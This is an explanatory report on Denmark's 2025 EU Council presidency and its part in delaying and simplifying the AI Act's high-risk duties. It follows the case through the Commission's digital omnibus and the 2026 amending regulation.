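# Denmark's 2025 EU Council presidency and the simplification of the AI Act

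## What could Denmark decide as Council president, and why was the AI Act in dispute?

From 1 July to 31 December 2025, Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states negotiate EU law. The presidency rotates every six months; Poland held it before Denmark, and Cyprus after. The Danish government entered the presidency wanting simpler digital rules, including a later start for the heaviest duties in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It also wanted stronger protection for children online. It could pursue these aims both as one government among 27 and as chair of the Council's meetings, a role that gave it more influence but less freedom to take sides.

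### How an EU law changes

Amending an EU law takes the same steps as making a new one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal and sends it to the Council and the directly elected European Parliament. In the Council, a working party of national officials reviews it article by article. Harder questions go up to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, and then to ministers. The governments agree on a negotiating mandate, which is the position they will defend against the Parliament. The presidency then takes this mandate into trilogues, closed talks in which the Council, the Parliament and the Commission work out a single text. The Council and the Parliament must both approve that text. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws made this way pass at the first reading or at the start of the second, so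 the later formal rounds are seldom needed.

Moving a deadline in the AI Act also requires the full legislative procedure, as Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, in June 2025. He added that changing dates would probably go faster than changing substance. Denmark therefore could not postpone any part of the Act by itself. Only the Commission could propose a delay. The Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives its reasons. EU Monitor's *Ordinary legislative procedure (COD)* explains that, on most subjects, the Council then decides by qualified majority. This requires at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, of whom about six million live in Denmark.

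### What the chair controls

The EU treaties contain almost nothing on what a presidency may do. Its powers grew out of the Council's internal rules and habit, according to Häge's (2019) research review, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*. The presidency decides whether and when a subject comes up, at what level, and how much meeting time it gets. It writes the discussion papers that frame a debate. During a negotiation, it keeps the shared negotiating text and drafts the compromises. It also meets governments one at a time, in sessions diplomats call confessionals, and learns what each would concede.

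The presidency cannot make other governments vote for a text. Working parties do not hold votes, though a chair may take an informal poll. The presidency must also get the agreement of the Council or Coreper before sending a letter that states a Council position.

Governments hand over these powers because 27 delegations cannot run a negotiation without somebody to organise it. They would have little reason to reveal their real limits to a chair who used that information for national advantage, so the presidency must be neutral, an "honest broker" in the phrase of the Council of the EU. The country in the chair sends a separate delegate to speak for it. The Council's handbook for presidencies (Council of the EU, 2018) advises the chair and that delegate to settle their relations before the meeting, so that they neither collude openly nor contradict each other. It warns that chairs who present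 the national view seriously damage their own authority, but concedes that neutrality has a political side, since every presidency chooses which files to push.

Häge distinguishes a presidency's power over the schedule from its power over the text. Other governments lose little when a presidency controls the schedule, so they tend to let it. When a chair bends a compromise towards its own country's interests, the governments that lose out have good reason to fall back on the formal rules. The research he reviews contains clear evidence of both kinds of influence, at least under some conditions, but he leaves open how large the effects are. A presidency that wanted simplification could thus fill agendas with it at small risk, while writing its own preferred dates into a draft law would have been riskier. For most of Denmark's term there was no such draft anyway, because the Commission published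 its digital omnibus, the package that included amendments to the AI Act, only on 19 November 2025.

### The AI Act's tiers and timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans the practices in the top tier. The original law listed eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk AI systems, the next tier, are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A third tier has transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. The great majority of systems fall outside these tiers and have few or no duties. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, have separate rules.

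The 2025 dispute was mostly about the high-risk tier, which has two parts. Annex III systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit. Annex I systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices or machines.

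A company that puts either kind of system on the market must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and control the quality of the data behind it. The system must keep logs, come with usable information for whoever deploys it, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and cybersecure. The company also needs a quality management system that includes monitoring the product after sale. Before the sale, it must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the requirements are met.

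The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applied in stages:

| Original date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties on Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on Annex I systems |

### The missing standards

Much of the high-risk chapter is written in general language. For example, it requires that a system allow effective human oversight but does not specify what a test laboratory would accept. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Standards are voluntary,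 but a firm that does not follow them must build its own argument that it has done enough, with more legal risk and usually more expense. This burden is heaviest for small firms.

The work fell to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the final law appeared, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies reported what the Commission called "significant delays". By April 2025 they were saying publicly that the work would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the Annex III duties were to start.

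Even that looked optimistic by September, when the Council of the EU circulated *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that JTC 21 had prepared for the Council's telecommunications working party. The slides projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, well over a year after the original deadline. The committee attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional measures. These included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, with the end of 2026 as the target.

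After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission must check it against the law and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption of conformity takes effect. Companies then need time to change their products. On the original timetable, a maker of recruitment software would have had to comply in August 2026 without a standard to follow. This gave even supporters of the law a practical reason to favour delay.

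### How postponement reached the ministers' table

The wider campaign against regulatory burden began before the trouble with standards. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued that accumulated EU rules raised costs and kept firms out of markets. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the Commission's simplification drive partly to that argument. The Commission aimed to cut the cost of administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. National leaders took up both targets in March 2025.

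The EU had already used a stop-the-clock, an amendment that postpones the date on which adopted obligations begin to apply, in its first omnibus package, on sustainability reporting. Poland, which then held the Council presidency, brought the idea to digital law. In April, its officials held a roundtable with the Commission and 13 industry associations and alliances. They collected the resulting suggestions in a note for the ministers' meeting of 6 June, published as the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One of the many suggestions in its table was to reuse the stop-the-clock where compliance tools such as standards were not available, including for the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

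The Polish officials presented that entry under "any other business", only as an idea from stakeholders for further analysis. Reporters treated it as a Polish proposal, with some reason. According to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*, the Polish digital secretary of state, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism himself in the public session. The episode illustrates how a presidency can promote an idea through a discussion paper, without a legislative proposal.

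Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the ministers that postponing parts of the Act should not be ruled out if standards and guidelines were late. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he was "very open" to longer deadlines, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reported. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but said the task was to synchronise clocks, not stop them. Most governments said nothing because they had not yet settled a position, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* (2025). The Council was therefore still far from a common position when Denmark took over.

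Standerski was more cautious than the headlines suggested. In an interview a few days later with Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, he said that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were ready, and he opposed an unconditional pause. He acknowledged a drawback to his approach, which is that companies help write the standards and have less reason to hurry if the law waits for them to finish. A short fixed delay might reproduce the problem six months later. He hoped that Denmark would continue the discussion.

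The heads of large European companies wanted more than a delay until the late standards were ready. In an open letter published on 3 July, two days into the Danish term, they urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop". The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 signatories, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The signatories wanted the pause partly to leave room for "further simplification of the new rules", and they wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Pausing the rules on general-purpose models was impracticable, because they were due in four weeks and no amendment could have passed by then.

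Campaigners objected to both the delay and the reopening. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), also from July, asked the Commission to focus on enforcement and warned that even targeted changes could weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty. The campaigners also complained that industry already had a heavy influence on the standards whose lateness companies were now citing.

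The Commission gave its first public answer on 4 July, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock," in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He also ruled out a grace period, saying that the dates were in the law and the Commission had to enforce them. When pressed on the standards, he said they would be ready when they were ready. His position was hard to reconcile with what Virkkunen had told ministers a month earlier, and Zenner was already describing the Commission as heavily divided.

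### What Denmark put in its programme

Denmark's published plans gave little hint of a fight over the AI Act. In the Danish EU Presidency's *A strong Europe in a changing world* (2025), the government set two headline priorities, a secure Europe and a competitive and green one. Digital policy was not a separate priority, and in June the Danish ambassador to the EU, Carsten Grønbech-Jensen, had described it as a cross-cutting tool for both, according to Ernault's *Outlook on the Priorities of the Danish Council Presidency*.

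Simplification, by contrast, appeared throughout the programme. The government called it a central priority and promised to put the Commission's omnibus packages first in negotiations, above all the one on sustainability reporting. It also promised to follow up the Commission's coming simplification package for digital rules, singling out cybersecurity and data protection, especially the burden of reporting incidents. On AI, it promised better conditions for investment and innovation, as well as Council conclusions on digital competitiveness, which are a political statement without legal force.

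The telecommunications chapter put children first, ahead of competitiveness. The government listed harmful content, addictive algorithms, screen use, unethical business models and the harvesting of data for profiling, and said it would work on enforcing existing rules and on future legislation. The chapter did not mention the AI Act's deadlines.

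## What did Denmark want changed in the AI Act, and who agreed?

On 9 May 2025, before the presidency began, Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's minister for digital affairs, told a member of the Danish parliament that she backed the AI Act's structure and principles but could accept postponing those deadlines if the standards were late (Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Jeppe Søe (UFG) stillet den 4. april 2025*, 2025). Another member asked about a digital moratorium proposed by the German industrial group Siemens. Stage Olsen replied in writing on 21 May that she was open to postponing certain parts of the Act but doubted that a moratorium on the Act itself was the right approach, because it might create more uncertainty (Stage, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA) stillet den 25. april 2025*, 2025).

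At the ministers' meeting of 6 June, where Poland presented the stop-the-clock idea, the Danish minister called for a general moratorium on new digital rules, as heise online reported in *AI Regulation*. This would not have suspended the AI Act, which was already in force. She also wanted to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which she said "creates enormous burdens" for European companies, according to Brandstätter and Newman's *EU data protection rules should be simplified, Danish minister says* (2025).

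Her ministry was more direct about the AI Act. Its *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, written for the Commission some time after April, has "stop the clock" in the title of the first recommendation. The ministry wanted the high-risk duties to start later unless the standards were finished and approved in time.

By July, when she was chairing meetings of her fellow ministers, Stage Olsen had broadened her aims and wanted the Commission's coming package to cover both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. "There are no sacred cows here," she told Kroet in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*. She denied that American pressure was the reason and said Europe needed simpler rules for its own sake.

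### The presidency's question to governments

The Danish presidency put the matter to the other governments in a discussion note for the 23 September meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. It drew up the note on 12 September, according to the register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Discussion note on implementation of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2025). Denmark asked governments how to respond to the late standards, which parts of the law to simplify, and what further help small and medium-sized firms needed, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries asked for input on AI Act's delays, simplification* (2025). One question was whether the delay could justify a "pause", according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

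In its note, the presidency asked for views without proposing a date, which suited a chair that had to stay neutral. It still shaped the discussion by choosing the speakers. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2025) lists the Danish standards organisation first, followed by the Commission's AI Office and the chair of the AI Board, a body of national representatives that advises on the Act. Governments were to exchange views after these speakers.

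On 10 October, the second day of an informal ministers' meeting that she chaired in Horsens, Denmark, Stage Olsen told Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, that a pause was legitimate and welcome. She said companies lacked the guidelines and standards they needed, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" She blamed the EU for not being ready. The ministers in Horsens do not seem to have debated a pause. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of discussions during the informal meeting of Telecommunications Ministers* (2025) records broad support for simplification, which came up in a lunch debate on digital sovereignty, but nothing on the AI Act's dates.

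### The Danish paper of 14 October

Four days later, the Danish Government (2025) answered the Commission's call for evidence on the digital omnibus. It wrote as a national government, and its requests did not bind the Council's other members. Seven of the requests concerned the AI Act.

Denmark's main request was to delay the high-risk rules by at least a year from the dates set in Article 113. Duties on Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, would then start in August 2027 at the earliest. The government argued that this would give companies the time to adapt that lawmakers had originally intended, while keeping "constructive pressure" on the standards bodies to finish their work. The ministry's earlier comments had made a delay conditional on the standards being late. Denmark now treated the standards as late and asked for a minimum extension half as long as the two years that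 Czechia and the heads of large companies wanted.

Denmark asked for two permanent exceptions for small firms. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized firms may already use a simplified form. Denmark wanted them to provide the documentation only on request, but did not say whether they would still have to write it beforehand. If they did not have to, an authority investigating a faulty system could find no record of its design.

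The other exception concerned the quality management system that every provider needs. Article 63 lets microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way. Denmark wanted to extend that relief to all small and medium-sized firms, which have up to 250 staff, reasoning that their AI systems would probably be less widely used and so pose less risk. This is a weak assumption for software, since a company with 30 employees can sell a tool that screens applicants for hundreds of employers.

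Denmark also wanted to remove duties that it thought repeated other EU laws. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Denmark proposed to drop this self-assessment for companies, arguing that it overlapped with the impact assessment in Article 35 of the GDPR and that small firms often lacked the expertise. National bodies that protect fundamental rights would check companies' conduct instead. Article 27 applies to few companies, although the government described it as a heavy burden on them. Apart from public bodies, it covers private firms that provide public services and those that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It also lets them build on a GDPR assessment they have already done. Under the Danish proposal, the check would have come after a system was in use,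 when people might already have been refused a loan or charged more for insurance.

Denmark asked to delete point (c) of Article 3(49), as its ministry had in the earlier comments. The article defines the "serious incidents" that providers must report to the authorities, and point (c) covers breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The other points cover death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. Denmark argued that other laws already punish breaches of fundamental rights and that too many reports would distract authorities from graver cases. However, many Annex III systems are high-risk mainly because they can discriminate. Without point (c), the maker of a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women would usually not have to report it under the Act.

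Denmark also wanted to weaken or remove two other duties. Article 4, which had applied since February 2025, requires providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Denmark wanted to turn it into a non-binding recommendation, because companies did not know what level was "sufficient" and were overspending out of fear. Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database before sale. Denmark wanted to abolish this requirement or limit it to essential, non-sensitive information, ideally held in a digital product passport rather than a new database. Much of the database was to be public, so abolishing registration would have deprived researchers and campaigners of a way to find out which systems were on sale.

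Denmark's remaining requests were modest, and the Commission could meet them all without amending the Act. Denmark asked the Commission to keep its detailed rules flexible for regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. It also wanted guidance on Article 9(9), which requires providers to consider whether a system could harm minors or other "vulnerable groups", and a single method for the impact assessments that public bodies must carry out under several laws.

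Outside the AI Act, Denmark asked for a more risk-based GDPR and for an end to cookie banners on websites that use cookies only for technical purposes or simple statistics.

### Could companies comply without standards?

Stage Olsen's remark that companies "can't comply" was too strong, since the standards are voluntary. The October paper argued more carefully that enforcing the full duties before standards and Commission guidelines existed would create legal uncertainty and disproportionate costs, especially for small firms. That argument is hard to dispute for loosely worded requirements such as human oversight.

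Late technical standards are a poor argument for delaying everything in the high-risk chapter. A company does not need a standard to enter its product in a database, and a bank does not need one to consider how its credit model could affect applicants' rights. A general extension would postpone these duties too. Late standards also could not justify permanent cuts to registration, incident reports or AI literacy. For those cuts, Denmark had to rely on its separate claims about cost and duplication, and it gave no figures for what the AI Act's duties cost.

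Civil society groups objected that a pause would leave people without protection. In July's open letter, 43 associations had warned that simplification "should not be used to drive deregulation", as Agence Europe reported in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. On 23 September, the day of the working party meeting, 31 organisations demanded timely implementation in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025). They wrote in the letter, published by epicenter.works, that every further delay put people's rights and the Act's credibility at risk.

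Denmark replied that its changes would not compromise the Act's fundamental objectives. A one-year delay does less damage to those objectives than the deletions Denmark wanted, and the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply in the meantime. But some effects could outlast the year. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If that cut-off moved with the deadline, many systems sold during the extra year would remain exempt.

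Another objection was that a pause would reward governments that had fallen behind on their own duties under the Act. Each country had to name the authorities that would supervise the Act by 2 August 2025. A week before that date, 21 governments had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025). The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, discussed the problem with regulators, campaigners and several governments at a round table on 22 September. According to Stieffatre, CDT Europe described the stop-the-clock debate in its report as a "vicious circle" that could lead governments to delay appointing authorities.

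The Commission's timetable gave some support to that worry. In early September the Commission pushed back its decision on a pause, partly because countries were late in setting up authorities, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (2025). Governments that had missed the deadline for setting up authorities were therefore helping to prolong doubt about another deadline. Denmark did not address this in the AI chapter of its October paper. Some governments at the round table partly addressed it by saying that any pause should be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended". A fixed end date would give a late government less to gain from waiting. Denmark's request for "at least" a year was less definite.

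The third complaint came from the Commission, which said in June that the debate was already doing harm. *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* (Andrews) reports that Virkkunen told ministers uncertainty had made companies less willing to engage with the process. Finnish officials at the same meeting noted the Commission's view that companies' commitment to complying had already weakened (Kaivola and Simpura, 2025, *Televiestintäneuvosto 6.6.2025*). A company that had hired staff and redesigned its product for August 2026 would also have spent money that a competitor who waited had saved.

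Stage Olsen had used much the same argument in May against Siemens's moratorium. She distinguished halting the whole Act from postponing the parts that depended on missing standards. The distinction is reasonable, but companies could not plan around it until the Commission chose a date. Until then, they had to prepare for August 2026 while a growing number of ministers told them the deadline might change.

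Regulators could also have kept the date and enforced it leniently. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, reminded Andrews that data protection authorities had given companies time to adjust after the *Schrems* judgments, in which the EU's top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Leniency would have avoided reopening the law, but it would have left companies formally in breach and dependent on authorities that many countries had not yet named. Ustaran thought a pause could help everyone, as long as companies kept preparing.

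### Who agreed

By late September, more governments favoured a delay than opposed it. Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia were against, while Germany, France and Italy had not committed, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* (2025). Stieffatre named Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters alongside Denmark. Sweden had also been arguing for later dates for months, as CADE noted in *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

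The four opponents could not have blocked an amendment by themselves. That takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and these four represent about 17%. Germany would have brought them just over the threshold, but it had been open to longer deadlines since June and in the autumn called for a one-year pause. France joined it at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, when the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked for more time for regulators and businesses. The two largest member states now wanted roughly what Denmark had asked for a month earlier. There is no sign in these accounts that Denmark persuaded them, and each government had its own reason to want a delay because the standards were late.

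The Commission resisted a pause for longer, at least in public. In mid-September Mario Draghi called on it to consider one, citing unknown risks. On 22 September Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told a parliamentary committee that an overall moratorium was "not on the table", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). When asked whether this also excluded a partial pause, he said only that the Commission's focus was on supporting companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. Denmark had asked for at most a partial pause, so ruling out an overall moratorium did not settle its request.

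Two weeks later, Bertuzzi's *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause* (2025) reported that the Commission still had several options open and had put off its choice until the November package. A leaked draft of that package contained no stop-the-clock for the AI Act, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November. According to Euronews (2025), drafts provided for a possible one-year grace period, under which authorities could impose fines only from August 2027. The AI Act's obligations would still have applied during that period, so a company without standards to follow would have been breaking the law from the original date. On 12 November, a week before publication, Virkkunen would not say whether the package would include a formal pause.

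## What did the presidency do with the digital omnibus, and what became law?

The package of 19 November 2025 included a postponement. Its two proposals were the AI omnibus, which amended the AI Act, and the data omnibus, which covered data, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. Denmark had six weeks left in its presidency to start the Council's work on both.

### A start date tied to the standards

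Under the Commission's proposal for the AI omnibus, the start of the high-risk duties would depend on when the Commission decided that companies had adequate support to comply, such as harmonised standards, guidelines or common specifications (technical rules the Commission adopts itself). The duties would begin six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. Without a timely decision, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

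Because of these final dates, the mechanism could only bring the start forward. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected Annex III systems, since the six months would have run past the final date, and the same was true for Annex I systems after 2 August 2027. Companies therefore had no guarantee that standards would be ready before the duties began, and they could not be sure when the duties would begin. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a "moving target". For example, a company preparing for December 2027 could have learned in January that the duties would start in July.

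The table shows when the duties would have begun if the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, two months after the standards bodies hoped to finish. The two examples are a CV-screening tool, which is an Annex III system, and an AI safety component in a lift, which is an Annex I system.

| Rule | CV-screening tool | Safety component in a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
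| Denmark's minimum of one extra year | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Proposed mechanism, decision on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

On this assumption, the lift company would have had five months less time under the Commission's mechanism than under the Danish plan. The final law gives it the year that Denmark requested, and gives the maker of the CV tool four months more than that.

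For many products, the delay will last longer than these dates suggest. Article 111 exempts systems sold before a cut-off date until they are significantly redesigned, and in the published regulation lawmakers moved that cut-off along with the deadline. They also clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off exempts later units of the same design. A lift manufacturer could keep selling an unchanged model for years after August 2028. Software makers revise their products more often and will probably lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

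The Commission also proposed several permanent changes. It wanted to replace companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and itself to encourage training. Providers would no longer have to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they have judged not to be high-risk, for instance because the systems do only preparatory work. The Commission's AI Office would supervise more systems directly. The Commission estimated the total savings at €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. Less than a month later, the Danish presidency asked governments to choose between several alternatives.

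### Denmark's six weeks with the file

The Commission presented the package on 21 November to the Antici Group on Simplification, the Council working group of national officials that negotiated the omnibus proposals. It was third on the Council's agenda for the meeting, behind the sustainability reporting package that Denmark had promised to treat as its first priority.

The Danish presidency assigned the digital omnibus to the General Affairs Council, where ministers for European affairs meet, according to its background note, the Council of the EU's *Simplification and digitalisation* (2025). When digital ministers met under Danish chairmanship on 5 December, the presidency instead asked them two broader questions, namely what the Commission should tackle in its coming review of all EU digital law and how to improve enforcement. In the note, the presidency still called for "realistic and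 feasible deadlines" and for standards that arrive in time, which was close to Denmark's national argument about the AI Act.

The ministers welcomed the omnibus but did not want to roll back protections for privacy and fundamental rights. They agreed that "simplification should not lead to deregulation", according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). This agreement committed governments to little, because any of them could describe a cut it favoured as simplification. Tar (2025), in *EU digital simplification package needs to lead to clearer rules, ministers urge*, also reported broad backing, along with warnings about overlapping obligations, new burdens and national security. At the same meeting, ministers adopted the conclusions on digital competitiveness that Denmark had promised in its programme.

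The detailed work stayed with the Antici Group, which discussed the data omnibus on 12 December and the AI omnibus on 15 December. For the second meeting, the presidency circulated a discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), with four questions. The first was whether governments agreed that the AI Act's timelines needed extending. The second was whether they supported the Commission's mechanism, supported it with a stronger role for member states or the AI Board, preferred dates that did not depend on support measures, or had another suggestion. The third was whether the proposed final dates were right, too early or too late, and the fourth was whether Annex I and Annex III systems should have different dates.

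The presidency did not recommend any of the options, although Denmark's own October request, a plain extension of the dates in Article 113, was closest to the third option on the mechanism. It did, however, call speed a matter of "utmost importance" and said it intended to proceed swiftly with the extension. It also limited the questions to timing, leaving AI literacy, registration and supervision for later. Putting timing first served Denmark's main national aim, but another chair might well have done the same, because the original duties would take effect on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment became law by then.

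The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII* (2025) lists the written comments that governments sent before the meeting, and the Commission answered questions during it. The presidency described the discussion as a "first exchange" that would help Cyprus prepare a compromise. Denmark did not write a compromise text, and governments had not agreed on a negotiating mandate when Cyprus took over on 1 January 2026. Six weeks was very little time for that, since several national parliaments were probably still examining the proposal.

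### From the handover to the final law

Cyprus circulated its own note on the AI omnibus on 18 December, before its term began, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII* (2026). It put the proposal on the agenda of its first Antici Group meeting, on 9 January, and had a compromise text ready for discussion on 30 January. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* reported that Cyprus had based this draft on governments' feedback, some of which Denmark had collected in December.

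Governments agreed on their mandate on 13 March. Observers expected a deal with the Parliament in late April, but a dispute over the product laws in Annex I delayed it, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposed centralised oversight of AI systems by AI Office*. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

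The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on Annex III systems would have begun. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act.

Lawmakers dropped the Commission's mechanism but kept its final dates, which are now fixed. Companies can plan around these dates, but the duties will begin then even if the standards are still missing. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, lawmakers wrote only that the Commission should have the support measures ready "in due time".

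### The dispute over product laws

The disagreement that delayed the deal was about the two sections of Annex I. Section A lists product laws that apply alongside the AI Act. The maker of an AI safety component for a lift, for example, must meet the AI Act's requirements as part of the normal product checks. Section B lists laws on products such as aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Lawmakers must write the Act's technical requirements into those laws later. The negotiations included proposals to move laws from Section A to Section B.

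Denmark, no longer in the chair and free to take sides, opposed this with two other governments. They set out their objections in a non-paper, an informal position paper, published as Denmark, Slovenia and Spain's *Simplification Without Deregulation*. They argued that the move would end several duties for the products concerned:

- running a quality management system
- the obligations on importers and authorised representatives
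- registration in the EU database
- transparency
- reporting serious incidents
- monitoring products after sale

The three governments also opposed a clause that would have treated a company as complying with the AI Act whenever a product law pursued "the same objectives". Two laws can both aim at safe products and still require very different things. The governments' main example was the Machinery Regulation, which does not specify how a company must govern the data it uses to train an AI system. They also found that the regulation requires only a register of complaints, while the AI Act requires a monitoring system after sale.

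They also argued that the omnibus had delayed the high-risk duties because common standards for all sectors were late, and that moving product laws to Section B would require separate standards for each sector, starting from nothing. This was a good objection from a government that had cited the missing standards to justify its own request for delay. The point about registration was weaker, because Article 49 covers Annex III systems, so a product that is high-risk only under Annex I had no registration duty to lose. Denmark had also suggested abolishing that duty a few months earlier.

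The final compromise moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft in Section A, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that the Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until separate standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards. These provisions address much of the non-paper's criticism, provided the Commission finishes the rules on time.

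For the laws that stayed in Section A, the regulation sets a narrower test than "the same objectives". The Commission may limit a particular AI Act requirement only if the product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The lift company in the example above may therefore have fewer duties in 2028 than the AI Act now lists.

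### What Denmark asked for and what the law contains

The table compares the requests that the Danish Government made in October 2025 with the published regulation.

| Danish request | Result | Published regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties by at least a year | Met | 16 months for Annex III, 12 months for Annex I |
| Technical documentation from small firms only on request (Art. 11) | Not met | Small firms keep the simplified form, and slightly larger firms may now use it too |
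| Simplified quality management for all small and medium-sized firms (Art. 63) | Largely met | Covers those without partner or linked companies |
| No rights self-assessment for companies (Art. 27) | Not met | Duty stays, but companies may reuse or refer to parts of their GDPR assessment |
| Delete breaches of fundamental rights from "serious incidents" (Art. 3(49)(c)) | Not met | No change |
| Make AI literacy a recommendation (Art. 4) | Partly met | Companies must support staff literacy but need not guarantee any level |
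| Abolish or reduce registration (Art. 49) | Barely met | Two fewer items of information for systems that providers have judged not high-risk |
| Flexible rules for regulatory sandboxes | Unclear | Commission still sets detailed rules, now including governance; national deadline moves to August 2027 |
| Guidance on "vulnerable groups" (Art. 9(9)) | No specific provision | General guidelines on the high-risk requirements could cover it |
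| One method for public bodies' impact assessments | Partly met | A template will let them reuse parts of their GDPR assessment |

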